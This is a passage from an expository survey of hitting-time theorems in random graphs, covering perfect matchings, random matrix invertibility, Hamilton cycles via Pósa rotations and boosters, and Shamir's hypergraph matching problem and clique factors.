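Tutte's theorem accounts for this parity problem. By the theorem, a graph has a perfect matching exactly when, for every set U of vertices, deleting U leaves no more odd components (components with an odd number of vertices) than there are vertices in U. The condition is necessary because the vertices of an odd component cannot all be paired with each other, so at least one needs a partner in U. The star fails the condition because deleting its centre leaves 999 single vertices, each an odd component, while U has only one vertex. The two triangles fail it with U empty, since they are two odd components and none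 are allowed.

If n is even, the number of odd components has the same parity as |U|, so any violation has at least |U| + 2 odd components. *Perfect Matching in Product Graphs and in their Random Subgraphs* (2024) uses this form for host graphs where Hall's condition is not enough.

In a random graph near the critical density, a violation with U empty requires the graph to be disconnected, which the previous section ruled out once no isolated vertices remain. If U is a single vertex, deleting it must leave at least three odd components. With high probability at most one of these is large, so at least two small ones were connected to the rest of the graph only through that vertex. These are most likely two vertices of degree 1. When U is larger, there are more small components whose only outside neighbours are in U, and the count is similar to the one for Hall's condition.

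Erdős and Rényi, in *On the Existence of a Factor of Degree One*, used Tutte's theorem to locate the threshold for perfect matchings. Heckel, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023), in *The hitting time of clique factors*, note that Tutte's theorem has no known analogue for hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two vertices. Like Markbreit, they credit the hitting-time theorem for perfect matchings to Bollobás and Thomason. Bollobás (1990), in *Complete matchings in random subgraphs of the cube*, proved the same result for graphs whose edges are drawn from a hypercube.

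The coincidence extends to several matchings at once. Bollobás and Frieze showed that, for every fixed k, a graph whose minimum degree has just reached k contains, with high probability, ⌊k/2⌋ Hamilton cycles that share no edges, plus a separate perfect matching if k is odd. When n is even, each cycle splits into two perfect matchings of alternate edges, so there are k in total. *A hitting-time version of Kotzig's conjecture in random graphs* (2026) constructs k perfect matchings at the same step, each uniformly random except for its edges at an exceptional set of vertices.

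### Before the last isolated vertex disappears

The largest matching covers almost every vertex long before the hitting time. Bollobás and Frieze showed that, once the graph is unlikely to contain two degree-one vertices with a shared neighbour, it has with high probability a matching that covers every non-isolated vertex, or all but one if the number of such vertices is odd.

For example, if a graph on 1,000 vertices has five isolated vertices, the largest matching typically covers 994 of the other 995. If one of the five then gains an edge to the large component, a matching can cover all 996 vertices that have an edge. When a second joins, that number is odd again, so the largest matching stays the same size. The third lets the matching cover 998 vertices, the fourth leaves its size unchanged, and the fifth makes it perfect.

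Bollobás and Frieze's proof supposes that every largest matching in a graph misses at least two vertices that have an edge. If small sets in the graph have more neighbours than members, then each of at least n/8,000 vertices is missed by some largest matching. Each of these vertices has at least n/8,000 possible partners that some largest matching misses along with it. An edge between any such pair would enlarge the matching, so the random graph must contain none of at least about n²/128,000,000 possible edges, which is very unlikely. To make this precise, Bollobás and Frieze set aside a random batch of about 64,000,000·ln n edges and treat them as if they had arrived last. Near the density where the pairs disappear, this batch is larger than the whole graph if n is below about 200 million, so the argument proves a limit theorem but gives no useful bound for smaller graphs.

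When the last isolated vertex v gains its first edge, to a vertex w, completing the matching can require many existing pairs to change. Every perfect matching must use that edge, so the other n − 2 vertices must already have a perfect matching among themselves. Since w is equally likely to be any of the n − 1 other vertices, the theorem implies such a matching exists for nearly every choice of w. It doesn't exist, for example, when w is the only neighbour of some other vertex, which would then be left without a partner.

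### Random matrices

A theorem about matrices strengthens the bipartite result. Addario-Berry and Eslava (2013), in *Hitting Time Theorems for Random Matrices*, start with an n-by-n matrix of zeros and change randomly chosen zeros to ones, one at a time. With high probability, the matrix first becomes invertible (its determinant is nonzero) at the step that removes the last all-zero row or column.

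Rows and columns correspond to the two sides of a bipartite graph, and a one in row i and column j corresponds to an edge between vertex i on one side and vertex j on the other. A zero row or column is then an isolated vertex. The determinant is a sum of products, each of which takes one entry from every row and every column and has a plus or minus sign. A product is nonzero only if all its entries are ones, in which case the corresponding edges form a perfect matching. So an invertible matrix always has a perfect matching, and the matrix theorem implies the bipartite matching theorem. (Addario-Berry and Eslava keep the diagonal entries at zero for convenience, but state that the result also holds when these entries are random.)

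The converse is false because the terms of the determinant can cancel. The 2-by-2 matrix of ones has two perfect matchings, which contribute +1 and −1, so its determinant is 0. The matrix theorem therefore also rules out such cancellation at the hitting time.

Apart from a zero row or column, the main obstacle to a nonzero determinant is the same as for matchings. If two rows each have a single 1, in the same column, the determinant is zero. These rows correspond to two degree-1 vertices with the same neighbour. Addario-Berry and Eslava show that if p = c(ln n)/n for a fixed c above 1/2, the rank of the matrix is, with high probability, n minus the larger of the number of zero rows and the number of zero columns. For c below 1/2, pairs of identical rows with a single 1 reduce the rank further.

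The proof for invertibility is harder than the one for matchings, partly because invertibility is not monotone. The matrix with rows (1,1) and (1,0) is invertible, but changing its zero to a one makes the determinant 0. Summing the failure probabilities over all steps again gives too large a total, because the probability that two rows are identical and each contain a single one is at least of order (ln n)²/n at each of about n steps. The proven bound on the failure probability is weaker still, of order 1/√(ln ln n), and this expression is about 0.43 even at n = 10^100. Addario-Berry and Eslava believe the true order is n^(1−2c).

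Addario-Berry and Eslava solve this by separating the timing from the rank. Shortly before the hitting time, only a few rows and columns are still all zeros. When the last of these gains a one depends only on the entries in those rows and columns, and the rest of the matrix is independent of them. They fix the positions of the ones in these rows and columns, prove that the resulting matrix is very likely to have full rank at any given density, and average over the possible positions and times.

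With high probability, the symmetric matrix that records the edges of an ordinary random graph is also invertible at the step when the last isolated vertex disappears. That result does not imply the matching theorem for ordinary graphs, because a graph with an invertible matrix may have no perfect matching. Two separate triangles, for example, have no perfect matching, but their matrix has determinant 4. The converse also fails, since a ring of four vertices has two perfect matchings and its matrix has determinant 0.

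## Why does a Hamilton cycle arrive when every vertex has two edges?

Hall's and Tutte's theorems reduce the existence of a perfect matching to the absence of one kind of violation, so the proofs only had to count violations. Nobody knows a comparable criterion for Hamilton cycles. Deleting k vertices from a graph with a Hamilton cycle leaves at most k pieces, because the cycle itself breaks into at most k. But the Petersen graph also meets this condition and has no Hamilton cycle. It consists of an outer ring of five vertices, an inner five-pointed star and five spokes joining them. Every vertex has three edges, the graph stays connected when any two vertices are deleted, and the spokes form a perfect matching.

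Some simple conditions guarantee a Hamilton cycle, but they require too many edges to apply here. By Dirac's theorem, a graph on n ≥ 3 vertices has one if every vertex has at least n/2 edges. For n = 1,000 that means at least 500 edges at each vertex, but when the minimum degree reaches 2, the average vertex typically has fewer than ten. The proof therefore builds the cycle from a long path instead of checking a condition.

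### The time scale

Komlós and Szemerédi found that the probability that a random graph with n vertices and m = n(ln n + ln ln n + c)/2 edges has a Hamilton cycle tends to exp(−e^(−c)), as reported in Frieze's annotated bibliography *Hamilton Cycles in Random Graphs* (2019, last revised July 2026). The probability that the minimum degree is at least 2 has the same limit.

The median for a Hamilton cycle is again at c = 0.37. With 1,000 vertices, that is about 4,600 edges, compared with about 3,640 for connectedness. With a million vertices, it is 8.40 million edges, compared with 7.09 million.

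The figure of 4,600 is an asymptotic estimate and is somewhat low. Using the formula amounts to assuming ln n vertices of degree 1 for every isolated vertex, or about seven when n is 1,000, but the true ratio at this density is above nine. Counting the vertices of degree 0 and 1 directly gives a median near 4,800 edges.

### Low-degree vertices are rare and far apart

To prove the hitting-time theorem, Krivelevich examines the graph at τ₂, the step when its minimum degree reaches 2. With high probability, the graph then has between (n/2) ln n and n ln n edges, so its average degree is at least about ln n. He singles out the vertices with fewer than δ₀ ln n edges, where δ₀ is a small constant, because a cycle could most easily miss them.

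With high probability, there are fewer than n^0.3 low-degree vertices, and no two of them are joined by a path of four edges or fewer. This separation matters because a Hamilton cycle needs two edges at every vertex, and low-degree vertices close together might depend on the same few neighbours for those edges.

The separation follows from counting short paths between low-degree vertices at (n/2) ln n edges. There are at most n^(r+1) ways to choose the vertices of a path with r edges. All r edges are present with probability about ((ln n)/n)^r, and given that they are, both ends have low degree with probability at most n^(−1.8). The expected number of such paths is therefore at most about (ln n)^r · n^(−0.8), which tends to 0 for each r up to 4.

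A later edge could still create a short path, but only by joining two vertices that are each within distance 3 of an original low-degree vertex. At most n^0.3 · (10 ln n)³ vertices are that close, so in a large graph each step creates a short path with probability below n^(−1.3). Fewer than n ln n steps remain, so the probability that any of them creates a short path tends to 0. No new low-degree vertices can appear, since degrees only rise and the cutoff stays fixed.

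A random graph with 1,000 vertices and 4,600 edges has, on average, about four vertices of degree 2 and thirteen of degree 3. At this size, these vertices tend to be far apart, but some can be close together.

### An expander with few edges

An expander is a graph in which every set of vertices up to a given size has many neighbours outside itself. Krivelevich's proof requires every set of up to n/4 vertices to have at least twice as many outside neighbours as members. He shows that the graph at τ₂ contains such an expander, with all n of the graph's vertices but only a small share of its edges.

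To construct the subgraph, he keeps every edge at a low-degree vertex and, at every other vertex, selects δ₀ ln n edges at random. An edge stays if it is selected at one or both of its ends or touches a low-degree vertex. The subgraph has at most δ₀ n ln n edges. The whole graph has at least (n/2) ln n, so the subgraph contains at most a fraction 2δ₀ of its edges.

Any set S of up to n/4 vertices in this sparser graph can be divided into low-degree vertices and ordinary ones. Each low-degree vertex has at least two neighbours, and these vertices are too far apart to share any, so together they have at least twice as many neighbours as members. If S has few ordinary vertices, together they have at least (ln n)^(1/4) times as many neighbours as members, because small sets in a random graph contain few internal edges. This is far more than the proof needs. The two groups of neighbours can overlap,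 but by at most one vertex for each ordinary vertex in S.

If S has more than n/√(ln n) ordinary vertices, all but a few of the remaining vertices are its neighbours, because any two disjoint sets of that size have an edge between them in the sparser graph.

The proof uses the minimum degree here. A vertex of degree 1, taken as a set by itself, has only one neighbour, so it would violate the expansion condition.

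Expansion by a factor of two also makes the graph connected, because a small component would have too few vertices to supply the required neighbours. But it does not guarantee a Hamilton cycle. The Petersen graph meets the expansion condition and has no Hamilton cycle. It has ten vertices, so n/4 is 2.5 and the condition covers only sets of one or two vertices. Each vertex has three neighbours, and any two vertices have at least four neighbours outside the pair.

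### Rotating a path

Pósa's method starts with a longest path and rearranges it. Suppose a graph on six vertices contains the path 1–2–3–4–5–6 and the extra edges 3–6 and 2–4. Adding 3–6 to the path and dropping 3–4 reverses the last part, giving 1–2–3–6–5–4. The new path has the same vertices but ends at 4 instead of 6. This step is called a rotation, and the edge 2–4 allows another one from the new end.

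| Edge added to the path | Edge dropped | Resulting path |
|---|---|---|
| (starting path) | | 1–2–3–4–5–6 |
| 3–6 | 3–4 | 1–2–3–6–5–4 |
| 2–4 | 2–3 | 1–2–4–5–6–3 |
| 3–4 | 4–5 | 1–2–4–3–6–5 |

The graph has no Hamilton cycle, because vertex 1 has only one edge. But rotations have produced a path from vertex 1 to each of vertices 3, 4, 5 and 6, so adding an edge from vertex 1 to any of these four would close a Hamilton cycle. With the starting path alone, we could identify only one such edge, 1–6.

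Pósa's lemma shows that an expander always allows many rotations. Let R be the set of all ends that rotations of a longest path can produce while its start stays fixed. By the lemma, every neighbour of R outside R is next to a member of R on the original path. In the example, R is {3, 4, 5, 6}, and its only outside neighbour is 2, which is next to 3.

To see why, take a vertex y outside R, and suppose neither of its neighbours on the original path is in R. Rotations then never change which vertices are next to y on the path. If some end x had an edge to y, a rotation using that edge would turn one of y's neighbours on the path into an end, which contradicts the assumption. An end x also can't have an edge to a vertex off the path, because that edge would extend a longest path.

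Each member of R has at most two neighbours on the original path, and the original end has only one, so R has at most 2|R| − 1 outside neighbours. The proof therefore uses an expander in which every set of up to n/4 vertices has at least twice as many outside neighbours as members, which means R must have more than n/4 members.

### Boosters

Suppose an expander of this kind has no Hamilton cycle. If we fix the start of a longest path, more than n/4 vertices can be its other end. Taking any one of these as the new start again gives more than n/4 possible ends. This produces at least (n/4)² pairs of a start and an end. Each pair is counted at most twice, so there are at least n²/32 different missing edges, about a sixteenth of all pairs of vertices.

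Adding any of these edges closes a cycle through all vertices of the longest path. If the path contained every vertex, the cycle is a Hamilton cycle. If not, some vertex of the cycle has an edge to a vertex outside it, because the graph is connected. Removing one of the cycle's edges at that vertex and adding the edge to the outside vertex gives a longer path.

A booster is a missing edge whose addition creates a Hamilton cycle or lengthens the longest path. A path in a graph on n vertices has at most n vertices, so adding at most n boosters, one after another, gives the expander a Hamilton cycle. The set of boosters must be recomputed after each addition.

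The argument guarantees at least five boosters in a graph where all sets of up to two vertices expand, but in the Petersen graph all 30 missing edges are boosters. The Petersen graph has a path through all ten vertices whose ends are not adjacent. Joining those ends creates a Hamilton cycle, and by symmetry adding any other missing edge does too.

### Finding boosters among the edges already present

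An older way to obtain boosters is sprinkling, or adding a few new random edges to a graph that already expands. *Hamiltonicity in random graphs is born resilient* (Montgomery, 2017) describes a version that adds edges in batches. Each batch includes each missing edge with probability 1,000/n², so it contains about 500 edges. Even if only sets of up to n/8 vertices expand, the graph has at least n²/128 boosters, so the expected number in a batch is at least about eight. With slightly more than order n batches, enough of them contain a booster to complete a Hamilton cycle.

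Sprinkling proves that a Hamilton cycle exists with high probability once c tends to infinity, because the extra edges then fit within the total. This form of sprinkling cannot prove the hitting-time theorem, because the cycle must already exist at τ₂, without any edges added afterwards.

Krivelevich avoids the extra edges by looking for boosters in the rest of the same graph. The sparse expander uses only a small share of the edges at τ₂, so nearly all of them remain available. But the choice of expander depended on the whole graph, so the remaining edges aren't fresh random ones. He therefore proves that, with high probability, every sufficiently sparse expander inside the graph either has a Hamilton cycle or has a booster among the graph's other edges.

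The proof weighs the number of possible expanders against the probability that one of them has no booster available. Consider a graph with m edges and expanders in it that use i of them. The expected number of bad expanders with i edges is at most about

(em/i)^i · exp(−m/17)

The first factor is an upper bound for the expected number of subgraphs with i edges. The second is an upper bound for the probability that the remaining edges miss all n²/32 boosters, which are about a sixteenth of all pairs of vertices. The expander has to be sparse because the first factor must stay below the e^(0.059m) that would cancel the second. It is slightly below that, at about e^(0.056m), when i is m/100, but if i were m/2 it would be about e^(0.85m) and the bound would be useless.

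For connectedness and random matrices, adding up the failure probabilities over all steps gave too large a total. Here the total is small enough, because the bound for each step is exponentially small and τ₂ falls with high probability in a range of fewer than n ln n steps.

To finish the proof, we start with the sparse expander and repeatedly add a booster that the graph already contains. The enlarged subgraph is still an expander because adding edges preserves expansion, and it stays sparse because at most n additions are needed and n is small compared with n ln n. The statement about boosters therefore applies after every addition until the subgraph has a Hamilton cycle, whose edges were all present at τ₂.

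Because of its constants, this argument is purely about the limit of large n. The final estimate requires δ₀ to be about 0.005 or less, so the cutoff δ₀ ln n stays below 1 until n exceeds 10^80. For smaller graphs, only isolated vertices would qualify as low-degree in the proof.

A recent alternative relies on stronger expansion. A theorem from 2024 guarantees a Hamilton cycle if, for a large enough constant C, every set of up to n/(2C) vertices has at least C times as many outside neighbours as members, and any two disjoint sets of at least n/(2C) vertices have an edge between them. The graph at τ₂ never meets this condition, because it still has a vertex of degree 2. *Hitting time for Hamilton cycles in pseudorandom graphs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solves this by deleting the low-degree vertices and joining two neighbours of each with an artificial edge. The proof finds a Hamilton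 cycle that uses all the artificial edges, then replaces each one with the route through the deleted vertex. The argument also covers pseudorandom host graphs. *Hitting time for loose Hamilton cycles in the random hypergraph process* (2026) uses entropy estimates for a related problem in hypergraphs.

### A rarer obstacle

A graph with minimum degree 2 can still have other local defects that prevent a Hamilton cycle. If three vertices of degree 2 share a neighbour w, a Hamilton cycle would have to use both edges at each of them, and so three edges at w. This is impossible because a Hamilton cycle uses only two edges at each vertex.

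There are about n⁴/6 ways to choose w and the three vertices. The three edges to w are present with probability p³, and each of the three vertices has exactly one other edge with probability about np·e^(−np). The expected number of these triples is therefore about

n(np)⁶e^(−3np)/6

For n = 1,000 it falls to 1 at about 2,400 edges and to about 0.0001 at 4,600 edges. For a million vertices it falls to 1 at about 4.1 million edges, roughly half the number needed for minimum degree 2. As with the obstacles to a matching, the exponent determines the order in which the obstacles disappear. The exponent is 3np here and np for a single vertex of degree 1.

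The rough method used earlier for isolated edges puts the expected number of triples near the threshold at about (ln n)³e^(−3c)/(6n²), and e^(−3c) averages 6 at the random time τ₂. If triples are the main remaining cause of failure, the Hamilton cycle comes late in about (ln n)³/n² of runs, or one in 3,000 for n = 1,000. The figures for connectedness and perfect matchings were 0.7% and 5%, so the Hamilton cycle theorem, which has the hardest proof of the three, appears to describe graphs of moderate size best.

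The triples become the main obstacle once graphs with a vertex of degree below 2 are excluded. Frieze reports a theorem on graphs chosen uniformly from those with minimum degree at least 2 and n(ln n + 6 ln ln n + c)/6 edges. The probability of a Hamilton cycle tends to exp(−e^(−c)/4374), where e^(−c)/4374 is the limit of the expected number of triples. With minimum degree at least 3, no local obstacle of this kind remains, and about 2.7n edges are enough for a Hamilton cycle.

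Something similar happens inside denser parts of an ordinary random graph. The k-core is what remains after repeatedly deleting vertices with fewer than k edges. *Cores of random graphs are born Hamiltonian* (2013) describes how, for k of at least 3, the core is typically empty until a single added edge produces a core with a fixed share of all vertices. That edge changes the graph as a whole very little. *Packing Hamilton Cycles in Cores of Random Graphs* (2021) shows that the 4-core has a Hamilton cycle whenever it is not empty.

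### The longest cycle before the last step

One edge before τ₂, there is typically a single vertex v of degree 1, and every other vertex has at least two edges. No cycle can pass through v, so every cycle lies in the rest of the graph, which at this stage is the 2-core. Nenadov, Steger and Trujić (2017) prove in *Resilience of Perfect Matchings and Hamiltonicity in Random Graph Processes* that, for any fixed ε > 0, with high probability the 2-core has a Hamilton cycle at every step from (1+ε)(n ln n)/6 edges onward. The longest cycle just before τ₂ therefore has n − 1 vertices, and adding the next edge creates a cycle through all n.

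Let x be the old neighbour of v, and w the new one. The Hamilton cycle must pass through x, v and w in that order. If x and w are next to each other on the old cycle, inserting v between them is enough. Usually they are not, and the graph must already contain a different path from x to w through every vertex except v. As with matchings, the theorem implies that such a path exists for nearly every w.

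Earlier in the process, when the graph has fewer edges, the longest cycle leaves out a few more vertices. A random graph on 1,000 vertices becomes connected at a median of 3,640 edges. With that many edges, it has between five and six vertices of degree 0 or 1 on average, and the longest cycle typically leaves out about that many.

In the limit, the 2-core first has a Hamilton cycle a third of the way to τ₂. Tomasz Łuczak located this point in 1987, and it matches the point where the triples of degree-2 vertices disappear. The ln ln n term is large at practical sizes, so for n = 1,000 the triples disappear a little more than halfway to τ₂. According to *A note on long cycles in sparse random graphs* (Anastos, 2021), once the average degree is at least 0.4 ln n, the graph with high probability contains cycles of every length from 3 up to the size of the 2-core.

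Earlier still, the average degree c stays constant as n grows. Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi proved that for every c above 1, the longest cycle contains a fixed share of all vertices. For large c, the share it misses is close to (1+c)e^(−c), the share of vertices with degree 0 or 1. At c = 10 that is about one vertex in 2,000. Anastos and Frieze (2019), in *A scaling limit for the length of the longest cycle*, proved that the share on the cycle converges to a limit if c is large enough, and Anastos later showed that c = 20 suffices. *The law of the circumference of sparse binomial random graphs* (2025) proves that the cycle's length follows a normal distribution in the limit. The best known bounds on the average length still leave an error much larger than the length's typical fluctuations.

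Krivelevich finds long paths at these densities with a depth-first search instead of rotations. The search keeps moving to unvisited vertices and backs up when it can't continue. Its current route is always a path, and no edge runs between a vertex it has finished with and an unvisited one. At some point the finished and unvisited groups are the same size. If any two disjoint sets of εn/2 vertices have an edge between them, each group must be smaller than εn/2, so the path contains all but about εn vertices. An average degree of (5/ε)·ln(1/ε) is enough for this. To cover 99% of the vertices, the argument needs an average degree of about 2,300, but the formula above suggests that fewer than ten would be enough.

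### More than one cycle

Montgomery and, independently, Nenadov and colleagues prove that the graph at τ₂ still has a Hamilton cycle after an adversary deletes edges throughout it, if the share deleted at each vertex stays below one-half by a fixed amount. This is the same limit as in the case of connectedness, and it prevents the adversary from deleting an edge at a vertex of degree 2, which would destroy every Hamilton cycle. One-half is again the best possible constant, because an adversary allowed to delete slightly more could disconnect the graph.

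A Hamilton cycle uses two edges at every vertex, so k cycles that share no edges require a minimum degree of at least 2k. Bollobás and Frieze's theorem, which also supplied the matchings in the previous section, shows that for fixed k, with high probability, k such cycles exist at the step when the minimum degree reaches 2k. For n = 1,000, a direct count of vertices with fewer than four edges puts the median for two such cycles at about 6,700 edges, compared with 4,800 for the first.

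In *Hitting time of edge disjoint Hamilton cycles in random subgraph processes*, Alon and Krivelevich (2021) prove a more general version, for k edge-disjoint Hamilton cycles, by repeating the argument with boosters. Suppose we have found fewer than k cycles and removed them. Each vertex has lost at most 2k − 2 edges and keeps at least two. The remaining graph still contains a sparse expander, and for every such expander it contains a pair of edges that together act as a booster. This gives the next cycle, and the argument repeats until there are k.

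Alon and Krivelevich cite an algorithm that gives each edge one of k colours as it arrives, without using any information about later edges, and never changes the colour. When the minimum degree reaches 2k, the edges of each colour contain a Hamilton cycle with high probability.

Much less is known when k grows with n. For the random graph at a fixed density, a series of papers proved that, with high probability, the number of edge-disjoint Hamilton cycles is half the minimum degree, rounded down. For the process, Chen and colleagues proved the exact coincidence for k up to a constant multiple of ln n, but the constant is less than a billionth. The first open problem in Frieze's bibliography is whether the coincidence holds throughout the process.

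## Does the pattern hold for triangles and larger groups?

The theorems so far concern edges that join two vertices. In an r-uniform hypergraph, each edge is a group of r vertices, called a hyperedge. With r = 3, we can think of the vertices as people and the hyperedges as available teams of three. A perfect matching is then a set of teams that puts every person on exactly one team. If the available teams for six people are {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}, the first and last teams form a perfect matching. Without {4,5,6}, person 6 is an isolated vertex because no available team includes them, so there is no perfect matching.

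The random hypergraph process adds one missing hyperedge at a time, chosen uniformly at random. Each hyperedge covers r vertices, so the last isolated vertex typically disappears after about (n/r) ln n hyperedges. For 999 people and teams of three, that is about 2,300 of the 166 million possible teams. A perfect matching, which puts each person on exactly one team, uses 333 teams.

A similar question arises for triangles in an ordinary graph. A triangle factor is a set of triangles that covers every vertex exactly once, and its local obstacle is a vertex in no triangle. Such vertices persist much longer than isolated vertices because a triangle needs three edges. On 999 vertices, the last vertex without a triangle typically gets one at about 12,000 edges, whereas the last isolated vertex gets its first edge at about 3,450.

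### Shamir's problem

In 1979, Eli Shamir asked how many random hyperedges it takes to make a perfect matching likely. Erdős remarked that one can usually guess the answer to such questions almost immediately, but of this one he said, "Here we have no idea" (Kahn 2019, *Asymptotics for Shamir's Problem*).

The proof for ordinary graphs doesn't extend to hypergraphs, because Tutte's theorem has no known analogue for them. A large expected number of perfect matchings doesn't show that one is likely to exist, since a few rare runs could account for nearly all of that number, as with isolated vertices.

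Early results therefore required far more hyperedges than it takes to eliminate isolated vertices. Heckel and colleagues list these results by expected degree, the average number of hyperedges at a vertex. For groups of three, Jeanette Schmidt and Shamir needed a degree that grows faster than n^(1/2). Alan Frieze and Svante Janson lowered the exponent to 1/3 in 1995, and Jeong Han Kim to 1/6 in 2003. Isolated vertices disappear when the degree is about ln n. If n is 10^12, the three powers are 1,000,000, 10,000 and 100, while ln n is about 28.

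In 2008, Anders Johansson, Jeff Kahn and Van Vu proved that a constant multiple of ln n is enough. Kahn's 2019 paper showed that the constant can be any number above 1, which gives the sharp threshold. *Hitting times for Shamir's Problem* (Kahn, 2020) completed the proof of the hitting-time theorem. For every fixed r of at least 3 and n divisible by r, the hyperedge that covers the last isolated vertex also completes a perfect matching with high probability. Kahn had thought this theorem "probably hopeless", but in retrospect he considers the sharp threshold the bigger step.

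### Counting the matchings that survive

Kahn's method starts with the complete hypergraph, which contains every possible hyperedge and a vast number of perfect matchings. It deletes random hyperedges one at a time until about (n/r) ln n remain. The aim is to show that some perfect matchings survive.

Suppose j hyperedges remain, and let a hyperedge's share be the fraction of surviving perfect matchings that contain it. Each perfect matching contains exactly k = n/r hyperedges, so the shares add up to k and average k/j. Deleting a hyperedge destroys the matchings that contain it, so a random deletion destroys a fraction k/j of the surviving matchings on average.

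Six people can form 20 teams of three and 10 perfect matchings, each made of two teams with no one in common. Each team is in one matching, so its share is 1/10, or 2/20. Deleting {1,2,3} leaves 19 teams and 9 perfect matchings. The team {4,5,6} now has a share of 0, because {1,2,3} was the only team it could be matched with, and the other 18 teams each have a share of 1/9. The average share is 2/19, which matches the formula.

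The proof tracks the logarithm of the number of perfect matchings, because successive losses multiply and their logarithms add. Losing a small fraction q of the matchings lowers the logarithm by about q. We can therefore add up k/j over all deletions and subtract the total from the starting value. With (n/r) ln n hyperedges left, this predicts about

(ln n / e^(r−1))^(n/r)

perfect matchings. Kahn proves that the hypergraph has at least this many at the hitting time, up to a factor of e^(o(n)), where o(n) is a term that is small compared with n.

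If the shares are very uneven, the average loss is a poor guide to a single run. If one hyperedge belonged to every surviving perfect matching, deleting it would destroy them all, even though the average share was only k/j. The proof must therefore show that no share exceeds a constant multiple of the average. Near the end the average is about 1/ln n, so in a very large hypergraph each deletion removes only a small fraction of the matchings. The differences between actual and expected losses largely cancel, and over the whole process they are very unlikely to add up to much more than √n, which is small compared with the predicted logarithm.

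Kahn controls the shares using entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random choice is. A uniform choice among Φ perfect matchings has entropy ln Φ. This entropy can be close to its maximum only if most of the hyperedges at a typical vertex are about equally likely to be in the chosen matching. For example, a uniform choice among 14 hyperedges has entropy ln 14, or about 2.64. If one of them had probability 1/2 and the other 13 were equally likely, the entropy would be only 1.98. So if there are many perfect matchings, most shares must be nearly equal. Kahn extends the bound to every hyperedge by comparing how many perfect matchings remain when he removes the vertices of different groups.

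The argument uses a large count to keep the shares even, and even shares to keep the count large. Kahn avoids circular reasoning by considering the first step at which either condition fails and showing that such a first failure is unlikely.

The proof needs an extra step at the hitting time. The vertex that was isolated until the last moment has only one hyperedge, so that hyperedge belongs to every perfect matching and has a share of 1. Kahn therefore first selects one hyperedge at each low-degree vertex, so that no two overlap, and sets aside all the vertices they cover. Every remaining vertex has degree at least a small multiple of ln n, and the deletion argument shows that these vertices have a perfect matching. But requiring these minimum degrees makes some deletions more likely than others, which complicates even the routine parts of the proof.

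### How large must the hypergraph be?

The same calculation shows that the theorem can be badly wrong for hypergraphs of moderate size. The table applies it to teams of three.

| People | Logarithm of the number of matchings at the start | Expected losses until (n/3) ln n teams remain | Predicted logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 3,704 | 3,725 | −21 |
| 999,999 | 8.31 million | 8.10 million | 0.21 million |

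A negative logarithm means that the expected number of perfect matchings is below one. For 999 people, the approximation overestimates this number. An exact calculation gives about 10^(−20) with 2,300 teams, and the expected number reaches 1 only at about 2,630 teams. The last isolated vertex has usually disappeared by then, so in more than 60% of runs the perfect matching appears after the last isolated vertex is gone.

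In Kahn's formula, the predicted number of matchings grows with n only if ln n is greater than e^(r−1), where r is the group size. This requires about 16 vertices for ordinary edges, 1,600 for groups of three, 500 million for groups of four and 5 × 10^23 for groups of five. Well below these sizes, a hypergraph without isolated vertices typically has too few hyperedges for a perfect matching, which can't be detected by checking any single vertex. The theorem holds for every fixed group size, but the number of vertices needed for it to be a good description grows extremely fast as groups get larger.

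### From hyperedges to triangles

An r-clique is a set of r vertices that are all joined to each other, so a 3-clique is a triangle. A clique factor is a set of r-cliques that covers every vertex exactly once. Heckel and colleagues prove that, for every fixed r of at least 3, the edge that puts the last vertex into an r-clique also completes a clique factor with high probability. For triangles, this answers a question attributed to Erdős and Joel Spencer.

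The proof derives the result from Kahn's theorem through a coupling, which generates a random graph and a random hypergraph together so that they can be compared. Oliver Riordan had constructed such a coupling at a fixed density for r of at least 4, and Annika Heckel had done the same for triangles. As *The hitting time of nice factors* explains, Riordan's procedure goes through all groups of r vertices one at a time and calculates the probability that each group forms a clique in the graph, given what it has already revealed.

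Suppose this probability is 0.010 and the hypergraph should contain the group with probability 0.009. The procedure tosses a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. If it lands heads, the procedure checks for the clique and adds the hyperedge only if the clique is present. The hyperedge then appears with the right probability and always comes with a clique. The coupling can fail only when the calculated probability is too low, and with high probability it does not fail.

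This comparison works in one direction only, because some cliques have no corresponding hyperedge, partly because cliques can overlap. Two triangles that share an edge need only five edges instead of six. In a random graph with 999 vertices and 12,000 edges, we can expect about 2,000 such pairs, but in the corresponding hypergraph we can expect only about 48 pairs of hyperedges that share two vertices. If a triangle with no corresponding hyperedge covered the last uncovered vertex, the graph could reach its hitting time before it contained all the triangles that the hypergraph's perfect matching requires. Triangles can also arrive together, because two that share an edge appear at the same step if that edge comes last, whereas hyperedges arrive one at a time.

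Three triangles can also force a fourth. If abx, bcy and caz are triangles, then so is abc, because its three edges are already there. Three hyperedges never force a fourth, so the proof for triangles has to handle these arrangements separately.

Heckel and colleagues show that, with high probability, the extra cliques do not affect when the last vertices are covered. Only vertices in very few cliques can be among the last uncovered ones, and with high probability none of them belongs to an extra clique. A rough count makes this plausible. The number of such vertices grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, and the extra cliques touch only a vanishing fraction of all vertices, so they are unlikely to include any of these vertices.

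Some hyperedges can still arrive at different times from their cliques, but only if they share two vertices with another hyperedge. There are about (ln n)² such overlapping hyperedges, and removing the mistimed ones has essentially no effect on the hypergraph's hitting time. The graph at its own hitting time then contains a clique for every remaining hyperedge, so Kahn's perfect matching gives a clique factor. Kahn had doubted that the earlier couplings could be adapted to hitting times, seeing "little chance of anything analogous".

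These arguments also work only for very large graphs. In a graph with 999 vertices, the average vertex belongs to about eight pairs of triangles that share an edge, so overlaps are common throughout the graph. Triangle factors are also rare at this size, with an expected number below one billionth at 12,000 edges.

The result extends to some other shapes. *The hitting time of nice factors* proves it for a class that includes complete bipartite graphs with at least three vertices on each side. In *Sharp Thresholds for Factors in Random Graphs*, Burghart, Heckel and colleagues (2024) prove a weaker result for a wider class, which includes cycles of every length. For each shape in this class, the number of edges divided by one less than the number of vertices is higher for the whole shape than for any smaller part, so no part is harder to find than the whole. They prove that the sharp threshold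 for the factor is the same as the one for covering every vertex, but not that both happen when the same edge is added.

### Loose Hamilton cycles

A loose Hamilton cycle is a cyclic sequence of hyperedges that together cover every vertex, where consecutive hyperedges share exactly one vertex and other pairs share none. For example, {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {5,6,1} form one on six vertices. Vertices 1, 3 and 5 each belong to two hyperedges, and the others each belong to one. When each hyperedge has three vertices, the total number of vertices n must be even, and the cycle has n/2 hyperedges.

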